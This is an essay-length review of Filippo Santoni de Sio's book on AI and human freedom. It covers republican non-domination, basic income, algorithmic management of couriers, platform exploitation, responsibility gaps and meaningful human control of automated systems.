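# Filippo Santoni de Sio's Human Freedom in the Age of AI

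## The book, its author and its main claim

*Human Freedom in the Age of AI* is a book of moral and political philosophy by Filippo Santoni de Sio, who works on the ethics of technology. It is about how artificial intelligence affects people's freedom at work, in the decisions of daily life, and in politics. Routledge published the hardback in a series on applied ethics on 29 March 2024, and the paperback on 29 August 2025.

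Santoni de Sio names a risk for each setting. Employers can use AI to control their workforce in new ways, which can lead to domination and exploitation. People who act with the help of AI systems may lose some of their ability to control their actions and answer for them, and with it some of their free will and moral responsibility. Governments and technology companies may gain more power to steer political debate, at the expense of free and inclusive participation. He thinks all of this is avoidable. His main claim is that people can still design AI systems that support workers' freedom, strengthen human control and responsibility, and foster democratic participation.

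These may not be three threats to the same thing. Philosophers usually treat free will and political liberty as separate subjects, and someone can have plenty of one and little of the other. TU Delft's launch announcement, *Book Launch* (2024), describes the book's approach as centred on social and political freedom, so the political sense of "freedom" has to connect the other two.

The twelve chapters consist of an introduction and four parts, which Santoni de Sio arranges as follows.

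| Part | Chapter topics | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1. AI and the future of freedom | 1–18 |
| AI, freedom, and design | 2. The limits of universal basic income; 3. The design stance | 19–50 |
| Freedom at work | 4. Algorithmic domination; 5. The exploitation of internet users; 6. Good work in a pluralistic society | 51–116 |
| Control and responsibility | 7. Four responsibility gaps; 8. Meaningful human control; 9. Its social dimensions | 117–198 |
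| Design for democracy | 10. Deliberation and experimentation; 11. Aesthetic engagement and anti-power; 12. Postcolonial and more-than-human design | 199–260 |

The longest part, at about eighty pages, is on control and responsibility, which Santoni de Sio had worked on for longer than the book's other subjects.

### From legal responsibility to self-driving cars

Santoni de Sio graduated in philosophy at the University of Turin in 2002 and took his doctorate there in 2008. Before turning to technology, he wrote essays on capacity, will, freedom and causation, according to his author page in the Italian philosophy journal APhEx. Moralists and lawyers use these concepts to decide whether a person is responsible. In January 2012 he moved to Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands, at first to study how cognitive enhancement, the artificial improvement of mental performance,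 affects moral and legal responsibility. He stayed until 2024, then took up a chair at Eindhoven University of Technology.

At Delft he began working on policy for self-driving cars. He wrote *Ethics and Self-driving Cars* (2016), a white paper that the Dutch roads and waterways agency, Rijkswaterstaat, commissioned from the university. He was then rapporteur for the group of fourteen experts who drew up the European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), which makes twenty recommendations to researchers, manufacturers and policy-makers. These cars raised his earlier questions about responsibility in a new form. When a partly automated car crashes, the person in the driver's seat may have had no real chance to prevent it. Engineers and regulators may have made the crucial decisions years earlier, so a philosopher studying responsibility for the crash also has to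 study design.

### Freedom as non-domination

Suppose the owner of a firm can dismiss any employee at any time, for any reason or none, but happens to be kind. Nobody there has ever been dismissed unfairly, and nobody expects to be. Are the employees free?

They are free if freedom means non-interference, a view that political philosophers associate with Isaiah Berlin. On this view, a person is free as long as no other agent obstructs or coerces them, and the owner does neither. They are not free on the republican view, which has its roots in ancient Rome and which Philip Pettit revived in the 1990s. It defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody holds uncontrolled power over you, even power that goes unused. Their security depends on the owner's goodwill, so they have reason to laugh at the owner's jokes and keep quiet about the overtime. TU Delft's announcement lists freedom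 as non-domination among the ideas that Santoni de Sio connects in the book.

The traditional example, a harsher one, is a slave whose master never interferes. Jonne Maas (2025) uses it in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, a Delft dissertation with Santoni de Sio on the examining committee, to ask when a technology company makes people less free. Shoshana Zuboff, who coined the term "surveillance capitalism", thinks people lose freedom when a company such as Google captures their data and steers their behaviour. Maas thinks the loss comes earlier, because the company's uncontrolled power is itself a loss of freedom and capturing data is only one way to use that power. The two views call for different remedies. If the wrong lies in particular acts, the company can put it right by behaving better, but if it lies in the company's power over people, better behaviour won't remove it and people need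 some means of checking the company.

Taken loosely, the republican view would count nearly every human relationship as domination, since everyone depends on others who could let them down. Maas therefore ties domination to arbitrary power. Power stops being arbitrary when something forces its holder to follow the interests of the people under it, and when those people control it, directly or indirectly. They need not use that control all the time, just as a rider can leave the reins slack while the horse goes the right way, provided that pulling on them would work. Marianna Capasso argues similarly in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* that authority at work is not illegitimate in itself, but becomes a problem when it leaves one party structurally subordinate to the other. The kind owner can therefore remain the boss, but a notice period, a union and a labour court would make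 the staff freer even if the owner treated them the same way as before.

Defenders of non-interference can reply that the risk of interference also counts, so the staff lose freedom in proportion to the chance that the owner will interfere. That deals with most bad bosses. The reply fails only where the chance is close to nil, and there some people see the arrangement as servile while others see a good job. This dispute matters less for the book than it seems to, because the companies and employers that Santoni de Sio worries about are mostly using their power already. The republican view adds a standard for judging the remedies.

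Santoni de Sio (2021) was already describing technology companies in this way three years before the book, in *Ethics of AI*, a review of a textbook by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh. He called the manipulative practices of Google and Facebook a symptom of a deeper problem, which is that the companies escape any effective economic, legal, political or social control. He traced their power to the design and monopolistic character of the infrastructure through which they acquire data, so he sees design as a source of the problem as well as a way to address it.

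### A university on someone else's platform

In a 2023 interview for *Humans of TU Delft*, in the university's news outlet Delta, Santoni de Sio explained the political side of freedom in everyday terms. People tend to ask how a technology affects them as individuals, such as whether it gives them more tools, narrows their options or shapes their identity. He grants that these effects matter, but widespread use of a tool also gives its makers power over everyone who relies on it. We can't see that power by looking only at the tool's effects on individual users.

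His example was his own workplace. Lecturers in the ethics of technology teach engineering students that technology is never neutral, then prepare their classes on Microsoft Teams or Google Drive because those tools are convenient or the university supplies them. He says that these platforms embody particular political and ethical views about technology and society, and that a university that relies on them allows "a sort of colonisation" of a public institution by private companies. This may affect which tools its staff can choose and even which concepts they can teach.

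Santoni de Sio doubted that the usual advice, to think more critically, is enough. Critical thinking is done by individuals, and the social and political environment may leave even a critical lecturer no other choice. He suggested that educators organise to defend the independence of universities. He did not claim to know why universities end up in this position, but he suspected that price and speed had something to do with it and wanted to hear from colleagues.

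The example suggests domination but doesn't fully establish it, because on Maas's account dependence alone is not domination. A university is a large customer backed by lawyers, a contract and data protection law. How much uncontrolled power the supplier has depends on whether the university could enforce the contract's terms or leave without too much difficulty. An individual lecturer has much less say than the institution, which fits Santoni de Sio's point that the remedy has to be collective.

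### The design stance

The design stance is the view that ethics should help shape a technology while people are still designing it, and not only judge it afterwards. If the makers build power relations into the technology, an ethical assessment after the launch comes late. Santoni de Sio explained what the design stance involves in the 2016 white paper, drawing on two related approaches.

Responsible innovation is the broader approach. It asks engineers, philosophers, policy-makers and the people with a stake in a technology to work on it together, starting early, while the options are still open. Value-sensitive design, a method that the computer scientist Batya Friedman and the Delft philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven helped to develop, adds more specific tasks. Designers first identify as many of the relevant values as they can, then translate them into concrete requirements for the technology,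 much as they would for strength or cost.

Santoni de Sio uses "design" broadly, to cover institutional design (law and politics) as well as engineering, and his term "socio-technical system" includes both. For a self-driving car, that system includes the traffic rules, liability law and testing regime as well as the vehicle. This breadth makes his main claim more plausible than it first sounds, because he is not proposing that better software alone will protect freedom. It also makes the claim harder to test, because a critic who says the answer is legislation may actually agree with him.

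The white paper has a good example of the difference the stance makes. Philosophers had been publishing thought experiments in which a driverless car cannot avoid a crash and must hit either an old person or a young one, or a motorcyclist with a helmet or one without. Santoni de Sio objected that these thought experiments assume a single futuristic scenario and offer no method for dealing with anything else. He wanted designers and policy-makers to consider several possible futures, including some they might decide to prevent, and to keep vehicles out of such dilemmas. He also argued that designers can sometimes remove a conflict between two values by inventing something that satisfies both.

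Values sometimes conflict, and freedom is often one of them. An alcohol interlock, which makes the driver pass a breath test before the car will start, would save lives, and so would a device that holds cars to the speed limit. People object to both in the name of freedom. Santoni de Sio (2021), in *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles*, gave little weight to the simple version of that objection, since even John Stuart Mill allowed limits on conduct that directly harms others. He took more seriously the argument that a legitimate authority should guide behaviour through public and predictable rules, rather than engineers doing so by altering machines, and that there is some value in people obeying the law because they see the point of it. He accepted that these arguments are relevant to nudging and to systems driven by large amounts of data, but doubted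 that they count as much against a simple device that blocks one illegal and dangerous act.

That concession matters for the later book because AI systems are mostly of the second kind. Someone who designs a system to protect people's freedom also gains power over them. By the republican standard, good intentions do not excuse that power, just as kindness did not excuse the owner of the firm, so the people affected need some control over the design.

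A related objection to value-sensitive design is that people disagree about values, so it is unclear whose values engineers should build in. For automated vehicles, Santoni de Sio reported that the European expert group started from the rights in the EU treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. The group derived seven principles from these rights, including dignity, personal autonomy, justice and solidarity. It added that people cannot apply the principles mechanically and have to specify and rework them in each context, through deliberation that includes those affected. Santoni de Sio noted that European values may not suffice for a global ethics of transport. Even within Europe, a charter can settle which values count, but not whether every car should have the interlock.

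### How the four parts depend on one another

The book opens with an unusual pair of chapters, the first on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, with no means test and no duty to work) and the second on the design stance. *The future of work* (2021), an article Santoni de Sio co-wrote, connects the two topics. A basic income would compensate people who lose out when AI changes their work. The article proposes going further and making the development of the technology itself subject to inclusive and deliberate judgment by society. The first part of the book thus presents a choice between compensating people for the harm and giving them a say in which technology is developed.

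The second part takes this to the workplace, where the republican idea applies most directly, since employers plainly have power over employees and can now exercise it through algorithms. The argument needs the third part too, although it can look like a detour into the philosophy of action. Workers who want to contest an algorithm's decision must find somebody who understands it, can change it and has to answer for it. Without such a person the power goes unchecked, and Maas counts gaps in accountability among the sources of digital domination. In the 2021 article on vehicles, Santoni de Sio also makes the link in the other direction, from control to freedom. Borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, he says that the chance to operate a system one neither understands nor can easily handle is not a variety of free will "worth wanting". On his account, such a driver lacks meaningful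 human control, the central idea of the third part.

Democracy comes last, and much of the argument depends on it. If people disagree about values and designers hold power over users, someone other than the designers has to decide what they build, by a procedure that the others can accept. The usual procedure in responsible innovation is a dialogue between stakeholders, but Santoni de Sio had doubts about it before he wrote the book. In the article on vehicles, he worried that well-funded stakeholders would crowd out the others, and suggested a more radical dialogue that deliberately gives power to marginal and dissenting voices. Maas is more sceptical, and argues that explainable systems and voluntary consultation will not end domination unless designers also take account of the legal and economic structures around the technology. Santoni de Sio had conceded something similar in his review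 of Coeckelbergh, where he wrote that practical steps towards ethical AI are unlikely to be possible if technological power keeps concentrating in a few hands.

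## Freedom at work: basic income, algorithmic management and unpaid data

Prominent republicans, including Pettit, support universal basic income. They argue that people who can live without their wages can leave a bad boss, so the boss has less power over them. Santoni de Sio shares their idea of freedom but devotes the book's second chapter to the limits of basic income. In Capasso's summary, Santoni de Sio objects that the policy is fatalistic, comes after the fact and does not address workers' real independence.

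### What a monthly payment leaves out

Santoni de Sio made the case earlier, with Almeida and van den Hoven, in *The future of work*. They first argue that people who propose paying the losers assume companies will develop AI as they see fit, when society could have a say beforehand.

The political philosopher John Rawls measured justice by "primary goods", things such as rights, opportunities and income that people want whatever else they want. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the same goods do more for some people than for others. A wheelchair user needs more money than someone who can walk to get around the same city, and without ramps no amount may be enough. Sen therefore looks at capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. By that measure, the same basic income may leave two translators who lose their work to software in very different positions, if one is twenty-five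 and can retrain while the other is sixty and can't.

Santoni de Sio and his co-authors then turn to Michael Walzer, who held in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that different goods call for different principles of distribution. Medical care should follow need, for example, and money should not buy advantages in every other sphere. They want a theory of justice to attend to the goals, values and virtues of each social practice. One of their cases is healthcare robotics. If a hospital hands part of its nursing to robots, a basic income can replace some of the lost wages, but it doesn't affect whether patients still receive good care or whether the remaining nurses can still nurse well.

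Finally, they extend the economic idea of capital to include mental capacities, as a source of value for activities that rely on AI. On that view, people whose knowledge and attention go into these systems are contributors as well as potential losers, so they are owed a say in the enterprise as well as compensation.

None of this shows that a basic income is a bad policy. Sen and Walzer give reasons not to treat money as the only thing that matters, and defenders of the policy can agree. They also don't need to predict mass unemployment. Chrisp and Martinelli (2022), in *The Case for a Basic Income in the Emergent Digitalized Economy*, consider the extreme predictions unlikely, but report that advocates see other trends in automation as strengthening their case. Defenders can add that public deliberation about technology takes years, and workers need an income in the meantime. They can also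 make the republican argument that workers who can afford to lose their jobs can complain more safely, so a basic income supports the participation that Santoni de Sio wants.

Capasso is not persuaded, because she thinks a basic income helps people leave work without protecting them while they are there or changing their employer's power. She also cites the political theorist Alex Gourevitch, who argues that money can't make up for the ties and creative activity that people lose with a job, and that it gives them little leverage in small everyday disagreements at work. The point about leverage is a good one, because managers know that few people will resign over a change to the rota.

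In *Radical Republicanism and the Future of Work*, Tom O'Shea avoids the choice by recommending a robust unconditional income and services together with workplace democracy and public ownership of productive property. This is probably the best answer to Santoni de Sio, although it concedes his main point, that the income is not enough on its own. His objection remains only as a worry about priorities, since a government that has paid for a basic income may feel that it has dealt with AI.

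### One courier's shift

Chapter 4 is about algorithmic domination, which Muldoon and Raekstad (2022) analyse in ride-hailing and food delivery in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*. They call domination algorithmic when software directly determines, at least in part, how uncontrolled power over someone's choices operates. Instructions can then reach the worker without a human first interpreting them or deciding on them.

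In an invented example based on the field studies that Muldoon and Raekstad rely on, Rosa delivers meals by bicycle and plans to start at eight one evening. At half past six the app advertises higher pay in the city centre, so she sets out early. The company changes the pay for jobs in real time, partly to influence when couriers log on and how long they stay. It bases these rates on a forecast, so the extra pay may be gone by the time she arrives.

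When an order appears, Rosa has to judge whether it is worth taking, whether a better one is coming, and whether refusing it will affect what the app offers her next. The app collects data on every aspect of her work but gives her little information for these decisions. In a 2016 study by Alex Rosenblat and Luke Stark, Uber drivers could see a passenger's average rating before accepting a trip, but not the destination. Companies change their apps often, so the details will have changed since then.

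Rosa is formally free to refuse. But if she can lose her account for a low acceptance rate, refusing carries a penalty, and Muldoon and Raekstad follow Pettit in counting penalties as interference. If someone choosing between X, Y and Z learns that Z carries a fine, her options become X, Y and "Z-minus", even if she still picks Z.

Later a restaurant keeps Rosa waiting, and the customer gives her a poor rating because the food is cold. A supervisor who knew the restaurant might have made allowances. Rosa writes to the company and gets a template reply. Good ratings can bring guaranteed hourly pay, and bad ones can lead the company to close her account, which is called "deactivation". Some workers have lost their accounts without warning or any right to contest the decision. At the end of the night she compares notes with other couriers on WhatsApp to work out how the app allocates jobs, while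 the company has everyone's data and analysts to study it.

Muldoon and Raekstad sort all this into three powers that bosses already had: controlling information, assigning tasks, and assessing people to reward or punish them. Software lets bosses use these powers on more people. A supervisor can watch only so many workers, but an app can adjust the options of thousands of couriers all evening. Muldoon and Raekstad still hold the owners and managers responsible, because they chose to install the system and they keep it running.

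Their definition may be too broad, since the weather also changes what Rosa's options are worth but doesn't dominate her. The difference must be that a single company sets the price, can set it for her in particular, and doesn't have to ask her. Even then, the company doesn't dominate her if she has some control over its power, most obviously by being able to leave. Pettit and the political theorist Robert Taylor argue that open, competitive markets or a basic income can give workers that control. Muldoon and Raekstad think their disagreement with Pettit here is about how the capitalist economy works, not about what freedom is. If they are right, the disagreement depends largely on how easily a courier can leave and what alternatives she would have.

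### Exit and voice

Capasso takes up this question using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between leaving an organisation one is unhappy with (exit) and trying to change it from within (voice). She thinks neither is enough in workplaces that use AI. Where a few platforms dominate a labour market, a worker who leaves one may end up on another with similar rules. Other employers may also use similar hiring software, and she cites research in which job applicants with non-Western names described changing their profiles to look more Western. Retraining also takes money and time. Capasso has written on AI and freedom with Santoni de Sio, so she is developing his position more than testing it independently.

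Her argument holds better for some workers than for others. A student with three delivery apps can switch in a minute, while a migrant who has little access to other work can't. Workers also see the arrangement differently. Shaf Hussain, a London courier interviewed for Green European Journal's *Gigification*, called the gig economy "zero rights and zero protection", but he liked not having a human boss and doubted that he could ever work for someone again.

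On voice, Capasso discusses a case from Bologna, where Deliveroo used a system called Frank to rank its riders by reliability and participation. Frank treated a late cancellation the same whether the rider was on strike, ill, caring for someone or just didn't feel like working, and riders with low scores could lose access to future work. Trade unions sued, and at the end of 2020 the court found that the system discriminated and ordered Deliveroo to compensate the unions. According to Capasso, the algorithm itself did not change. The unions' challenge was some check on the system's power, but it came late and had little effect.

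Workers also resist on their own. Some riders slow down to avoid distant jobs, and some mask their GPS data. Dasgupta et al. (2026), in *Algorithmic management and worker agency*, warn that platforms keep adapting to such tactics, which may leave workers with less room to resist each time.

### Unpredictable managers

In *Freedom under algorithms*, Donoghue (2025) describes a different loss of freedom. He starts from a feminist account on which people are free when they can shape their lives through their own choices. That requires some ability to foresee what their choices will lead to. He imagines a woman who orders the healthiest dish on the menu and every time gets something unrelated to her order. She can still choose, but her choices no longer help her to eat well.

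Couriers and drivers told Donoghue that they had lost jobs or whole accounts without knowing why. He says workers experience the software that manages them as random, though he doesn't claim that it is, and he argues that such systems become harder to predict as they become more adaptable. A human boss is easier to predict because people have a lifetime's practice at reading other people. One consequence is that some Uber drivers, according to researchers, don't use their contractual right to refuse a passenger who seems dangerous, for fear of deactivation.

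The Asian Law Caucus and Rideshare Drivers United surveyed 810 Uber and Lyft drivers in 2023. Two-thirds had been deactivated, temporarily or permanently, and for 81% driving was the main source of income. After deactivation, 18% lost their car and 12% lost their home. These percentages may not hold for drivers in general, because Rideshare Drivers United campaigns on this issue and drivers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

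Explanations are of limited help. An app could tell a driver that three more trips on Friday would have earned a £75 bonus. Donoghue replies that the driver would learn this only after making the choice, and that the rules may have changed by the following Friday. He is right that unpredictability is unavoidable in such software, but the job could be done without it. A British drivers' union wants Uber to replace dynamic pricing with £2.50 a mile plus 50p a minute, a rate any driver could predict. The drivers' status as independent contractors also matters, as Donoghue accepts, because it makes them easier to dismiss.

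A worker can have predictable pay and still be dominated, though. If the company fixed the rate at half of what the union wants, Rosa could plan her week but would still have no say over her pay.

### What European law requires

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) addresses several of these complaints. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. They must presume that someone is an employee when the facts indicate that the platform controls and directs them, and the platform must then prove otherwise. Platforms must tell people which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, what the main parameters are and how much weight each carries. They must provide this information before making changes that affect working conditions. A person must make any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must give written reasons. The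 worker can ask for a review, which the platform must answer within two weeks. Most of these rules also cover the genuinely self-employed.

This would be a real improvement for Rosa, and the advance notice partly answers Donoghue's objection to explanations. But dynamic pricing remains legal, and platforms must inform and consult employees' representatives about new systems but still make the final decision themselves. The Directive also covers only platform work, so it does not help a warehouse employee whose shifts are set by similar software.

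Muldoon and Raekstad would go further and change who owns the platform. CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery co-operatives, has its own software for matching couriers with orders and planning routes. The software does much of what a corporate app does, but the couriers can decide together what counts as a reasonable delivery time. Muldoon and Raekstad admit that co-operatives may struggle against rivals that pay less, and that managers can come to dominate members who don't take part. If they are right that the problem lies in who controls the app, redesigning it will help only as far as the redesign also changes who has control.

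### Do platforms exploit their users?

People who use search engines and social networks also supply something of value, but without pay. Santoni de Sio titled chapter 5 "Against the exploitation of internet users". In *Exploitation in the Platform Age*, Susser observes that critics of digital platforms often say big tech "exploits" us, and asks what the charge adds to complaints about surveillance and bias.

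To exploit someone is, roughly, to take unfair advantage of them. Platforms clearly gain from users' data, so the dispute is about whether they do so unfairly. People can be exploited even when they consent and benefit, so the dispute isn't settled by the fact that users agree to the terms and get email, maps and a way to keep up with their friends in return. For example, a driver stuck in a snowstorm may gladly pay ten times the normal price for a tow and be better off for it, but the tow-truck owner still takes unfair advantage of the driver.

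It is hard to show that users get a bad deal in this sense. One person's data is worth little until a company combines it with millions of other people's, and the company's engineers and servers add value too. The idea from *The future of work* that mental capacities are a kind of capital supports the claim that users contribute something, but it doesn't settle what they should get back, and the free service may be a fair return.

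The better complaint is that the company sets the terms and users can't negotiate them. Anyone who leaves a social network also leaves their friends behind. This is closer to domination, and paying users wouldn't necessarily fix it, because the company could still keep all of its power over them.

Muldoon (2022) similarly argues in *Data-owning democracy or digital socialism?* that taxes on technology companies reduce their profits but still let them decide how to use the data. He thinks data protection law curbs the worst practices but gives citizens none of the data's value. He compares two more ambitious proposals.

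The political theorist Roberta Fischli's data-owning democracy has two layers. In the first, citizens collectively own the data from public platforms. In a pilot in Barcelona and Amsterdam, for instance, residents could control where sensors measured noise and air quality. In the second, people automatically receive copies of the data that commercial services hold about them. They can sell the copies, donate them to research or pool them in a co-operative, whose elected representatives bargain with buyers. The weak point is that the platform keeps its own copy, so a co-operative gains little leverage over the platform by withholding data from other buyers.

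Muldoon prefers digital socialism, in which society owns the main digital services and workers can run individual firms. He objects that data-owning democracy does not bring democracy to the workplace, is too narrow because it centres on personal data, and leaves long-term investment in technology outside democratic control. His proposal would change the balance of power more, but he concedes that data-owning democracy looks more feasible. He bases his proposal on freedom as collective self-government, which requires more of citizens than non-domination does, and people who only want a check on a platform's power may not want to help run it.

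### Good work and state neutrality

Workers with a say over AI would ask for different things. Some want interesting tasks, while others would accept dull ones for better pay or a free afternoon. *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (2023), a review of the theory and evidence, found that the relationship between work and meaning varies greatly between workers and over time. So a state that promotes meaningful work may favour some people's idea of it over others'. Chapter 6, on good work in a pluralistic society, addresses this problem.

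Political liberals, who follow Rawls's later work, hold that a state may use its power only for reasons that all reasonable citizens can accept, whatever their view of the good life. Place (2025), in *Can Political Liberals Have a Coherent Position on AI and Work?*, argues that the usual criticisms of AI at work fail this test. The argument from alienation rests on the idea that people should be able to identify with their work, and many have no such wish. The argument from domination can rule out a bargain that a reasonable person might accept, such as taking orders from an app in exchange for flexible hours. Arguments from autonomy have the same problem. Place cites a study of delivery riders in which one enjoyed the changing streets and the people he met. The researcher called the riders' sense of autonomy an illusion, but Place thinks this judgment relies on a particular ideal of autonomy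 that the riders may not share.

Pettit's republican answer is that non-domination is itself a primary good, something people have reason to want whatever their plans, so a state that protects it isn't favouring some plans over others. Rawls came close to this when he wrote that in a just society "no one need be servilely dependent on others". But people may trade away some other primary goods, such as income, and it is not obvious why they shouldn't trade away non-domination too. One reason might be that the trade affects others, since a courier who accepts bad terms makes it harder for other couriers to refuse them.

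Place wants to keep the criticisms, and bases them on what Rawls called the two moral powers: the capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of the good life, and a sense of justice. Every citizen has an interest in both, and work can damage either. On this basis he supports a social minimum, a voice for workers and help for those who want to own firms together. These are close to O'Shea's proposals, although Place would leave people free to choose, for the money, a job in which they are controlled.

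Santoni de Sio's framework partly fits this approach. Capabilities are options, and the state can widen people's options without telling them which to take. IFOW's *An egalitarian future of work*, for example, suggests that generative AI could help less skilled workers develop their capabilities, but it doesn't expect the benefits to spread equally unless governments act. Spencer (2026), in *Envisioning the Future of Work*, wants technology to reduce the burden of work as well as raise its quality, which leaves room for people who would rather work less.

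Walzer's part is harder to reconcile with neutrality, because it asks the state to protect the virtues of particular practices, and nurses disagree about what good nursing is. The state has to take a view for some purposes, such as licensing nurses, but it can justify standards of care by their benefit to patients, without claiming that nursing is a noble way to live. It has no similar justification for requiring that delivery work be meaningful to couriers. If Hussain prefers the app to a human boss, a political liberal would let him use it. A republican can agree and still want the company to give reasons before it closes his account.

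## Responsibility gaps and meaningful human control

A company can give a courier its reasons for closing his account only if somebody there knows them. European law now requires a person to make that decision, but the person may rely on a score that nobody in the office can explain. Chapters 7 to 9 of the book discuss problems of this kind. Several articles that Santoni de Sio wrote with colleagues during his Delft years cover the same subjects and set out the theory in detail.

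The debate goes back to 2004, when the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a dilemma about machines that learn from experience. Nobody can fully predict or control what such a machine will do, yet people are responsible only for what they can foresee and control. So society must either do without these machines or accept that sometimes no human is responsible for what they do. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in 2007. The laws of war require that someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths, so he concluded that armies should not use weapons if nobody can be held responsible for the deaths they cause.

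### Four gaps

Matthias was concerned with blame, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that "responsibility" has at least four relevant meanings, and that AI can create a gap in each.

Culpability means deserving blame for a wrong that one intended, foresaw or could have prevented. An automated car depends on its driver, its manufacturer, several software suppliers, data from other drivers, and the agencies that set standards and issue licences. After an avoidable crash, everyone involved may have a good excuse, because none of them could have predicted or prevented it alone. Large bureaucracies had this "problem of many hands" long before AI, but software that learns and is hard to interpret creates new excuses. People who expect to escape blame have less reason to take care. Victims are less likely to get compensation, and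 the public may look for a scapegoat.

Moral accountability is the everyday duty to explain oneself to other people. A doctor who uses an AI system for diagnosis may be unable to explain her conclusion to a patient, since even the designers don't fully know how the system separates the sick from the healthy. Companies make this worse when they keep their systems secret. Rosa, the courier in the earlier example, faced a small case of the same gap when she got a template reply about her rating. The gap matters even when nobody is harmed, because people understand their own actions partly by giving each other reasons.

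Public accountability is the corresponding duty of officials towards citizens. Case managers who met claimants in person used to have considerable discretion. When an agency automates its decisions, much of that discretion moves to the programmers who turn the law into software and the analysts who handle the data, many of whom work for private contractors. Virginia Eubanks describes in *Automating Inequality* how contractors for some US states could not or would not explain the errors in their welfare systems. If several agencies have passed the data along, a citizen may not even find out whom to ask.

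Active responsibility is a forward-looking duty to prevent certain harms and promote certain goals. Some people don't recognise this duty, like a technology manager who sincerely believes that she benefits the public by making life more comfortable, and that her product's effects on privacy are not her concern. Others recognise it but can't fulfil it. Soldiers with a new AI weapon may know the law and still break it because they lack training or can't resist pressure from their superiors.

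### Fatalism, deflationism and solutionism

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias a fatalist because he treats the responsibility gap as new and impossible to close. They reply that the gap is partly old, and that a machine's unpredictability does not always excuse the people who use it. A commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission can be culpable for the civilians it kills. A manager can also be culpable if they put a car on the road knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough.

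A stronger reply is that there is no culpability gap at all. If the decision to use the machine was reckless, whoever made it is to blame, and if everyone took reasonable care, the harm was an accident for which no one deserves blame. Veluwenkamp (2022) lists several philosophers who deny that technology creates responsibility gaps, and others, such as Peter Königs, who ask whether gaps are a problem in themselves.

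Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a similar position deflationism. Its simplest version is that a machine that saves lives is worth some loss of responsibility. They reject this because it neglects individual rights and the fair distribution of risk. Simpson and Müller have a better version. Bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, and we accept this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept AI on similar terms, provided that it reduces risk overall and for each person involved, and that its failure rate is as low as technically feasible.

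Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable. But they object that engineers and courts know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, while its meaning for AI is disputed. Under a standard of technical feasibility, engineers could also end up deciding among themselves what counts as reasonable care. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci compare this with medical negligence, where courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of good practice.

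The argument that there is no responsibility gap works well when one person made a clearly reckless decision, but less well when twenty people each made a small mistake that deserves little blame. Even if the argument succeeded in every case, it would address only culpability. The doctor still couldn't explain her diagnosis, and the citizen still wouldn't know whom to ask.

The third mistake, solutionism, is to expect one new tool to fix everything. Explainable AI may let a few experts reconstruct a decision months later without giving anyone the chance to prevent it. Explainability is not always necessary either, since a commander can sometimes be responsible just by knowing the limits of what she deploys. No-fault compensation would pay victims, but it does nothing about risky conduct that causes no provable harm, and rich companies can treat the payments as a cost of business.

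In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) adopt a proposal to speak of control gaps instead of responsibility gaps. The task is then to build systems with morally acceptable risks rather than to find someone to blame. This avoids the argument about whether culpability is ever really missing, but "acceptable risk" doesn't cover everything in the 2021 article. A diagnostic system could be very safe and still leave patients without an explanation. Veluwenkamp points out that the right people need control over these systems even if responsibility gaps don't exist.

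### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. The British organisation Article 36 introduced it into that debate in 2013. According to Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues (2024), in *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems*, the opening chapter of a research handbook that Santoni de Sio helped to write, many states adopted the phrase quickly because it was easy to understand, left room for some autonomy in weapons, and spared diplomats from defining "autonomy". The campaigners argued that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts him to is not really in control, but nobody had a detailed account of what would count as meaningful control.

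*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) takes its account of control from the philosophy of free will. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes, as long as they have "guidance control". This requires that the process leading to the action respond to reasons and be the person's own. Someone with agoraphobia may be unable to go out and help a stranger in the street despite seeing an excellent reason to do so, which means the process doesn't respond to reasons. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's.

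Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this process beyond the individual mind to include machines and the organisations around them, and turn the two requirements into design conditions. The first, tracking, requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant humans. A system that meets this condition would behave differently if the reasons or the facts were different. They illustrate this with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow in the background. It was usually right, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

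The second condition is tracing. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink. With complex machines, the earlier decision may be another person's, such as a designer's. Tracing therefore requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. If the programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and the commanders accept it but overestimate the weapon, the system fails the condition even though everyone means well.

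People can still do wrong with a system that meets both conditions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war but uses it to gain a military advantage. She is culpable because she is in control.

### Whose reasons?

The 2018 article left open which reasons a system should track. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) arrange these reasons by how closely they influence behaviour. A proximal reason is simple and close to the action, like a driver's intention to brake now. A distal reason is more general and remote, like her plan to get home safely. Traffic laws and social norms are more remote still.

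These reasons can conflict. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine John driving home late and passing an accident. He ought to stop and help but doesn't feel like it, so he accelerates. The car disconnects the pedals, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest, giving the law's reasons priority over his. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio are not necessarily recommending such a car, and they leave it to public debate which reasons should take priority. This conflict is the hard part for the book's theme of freedom, because giving society more control over the car can reduce John's.

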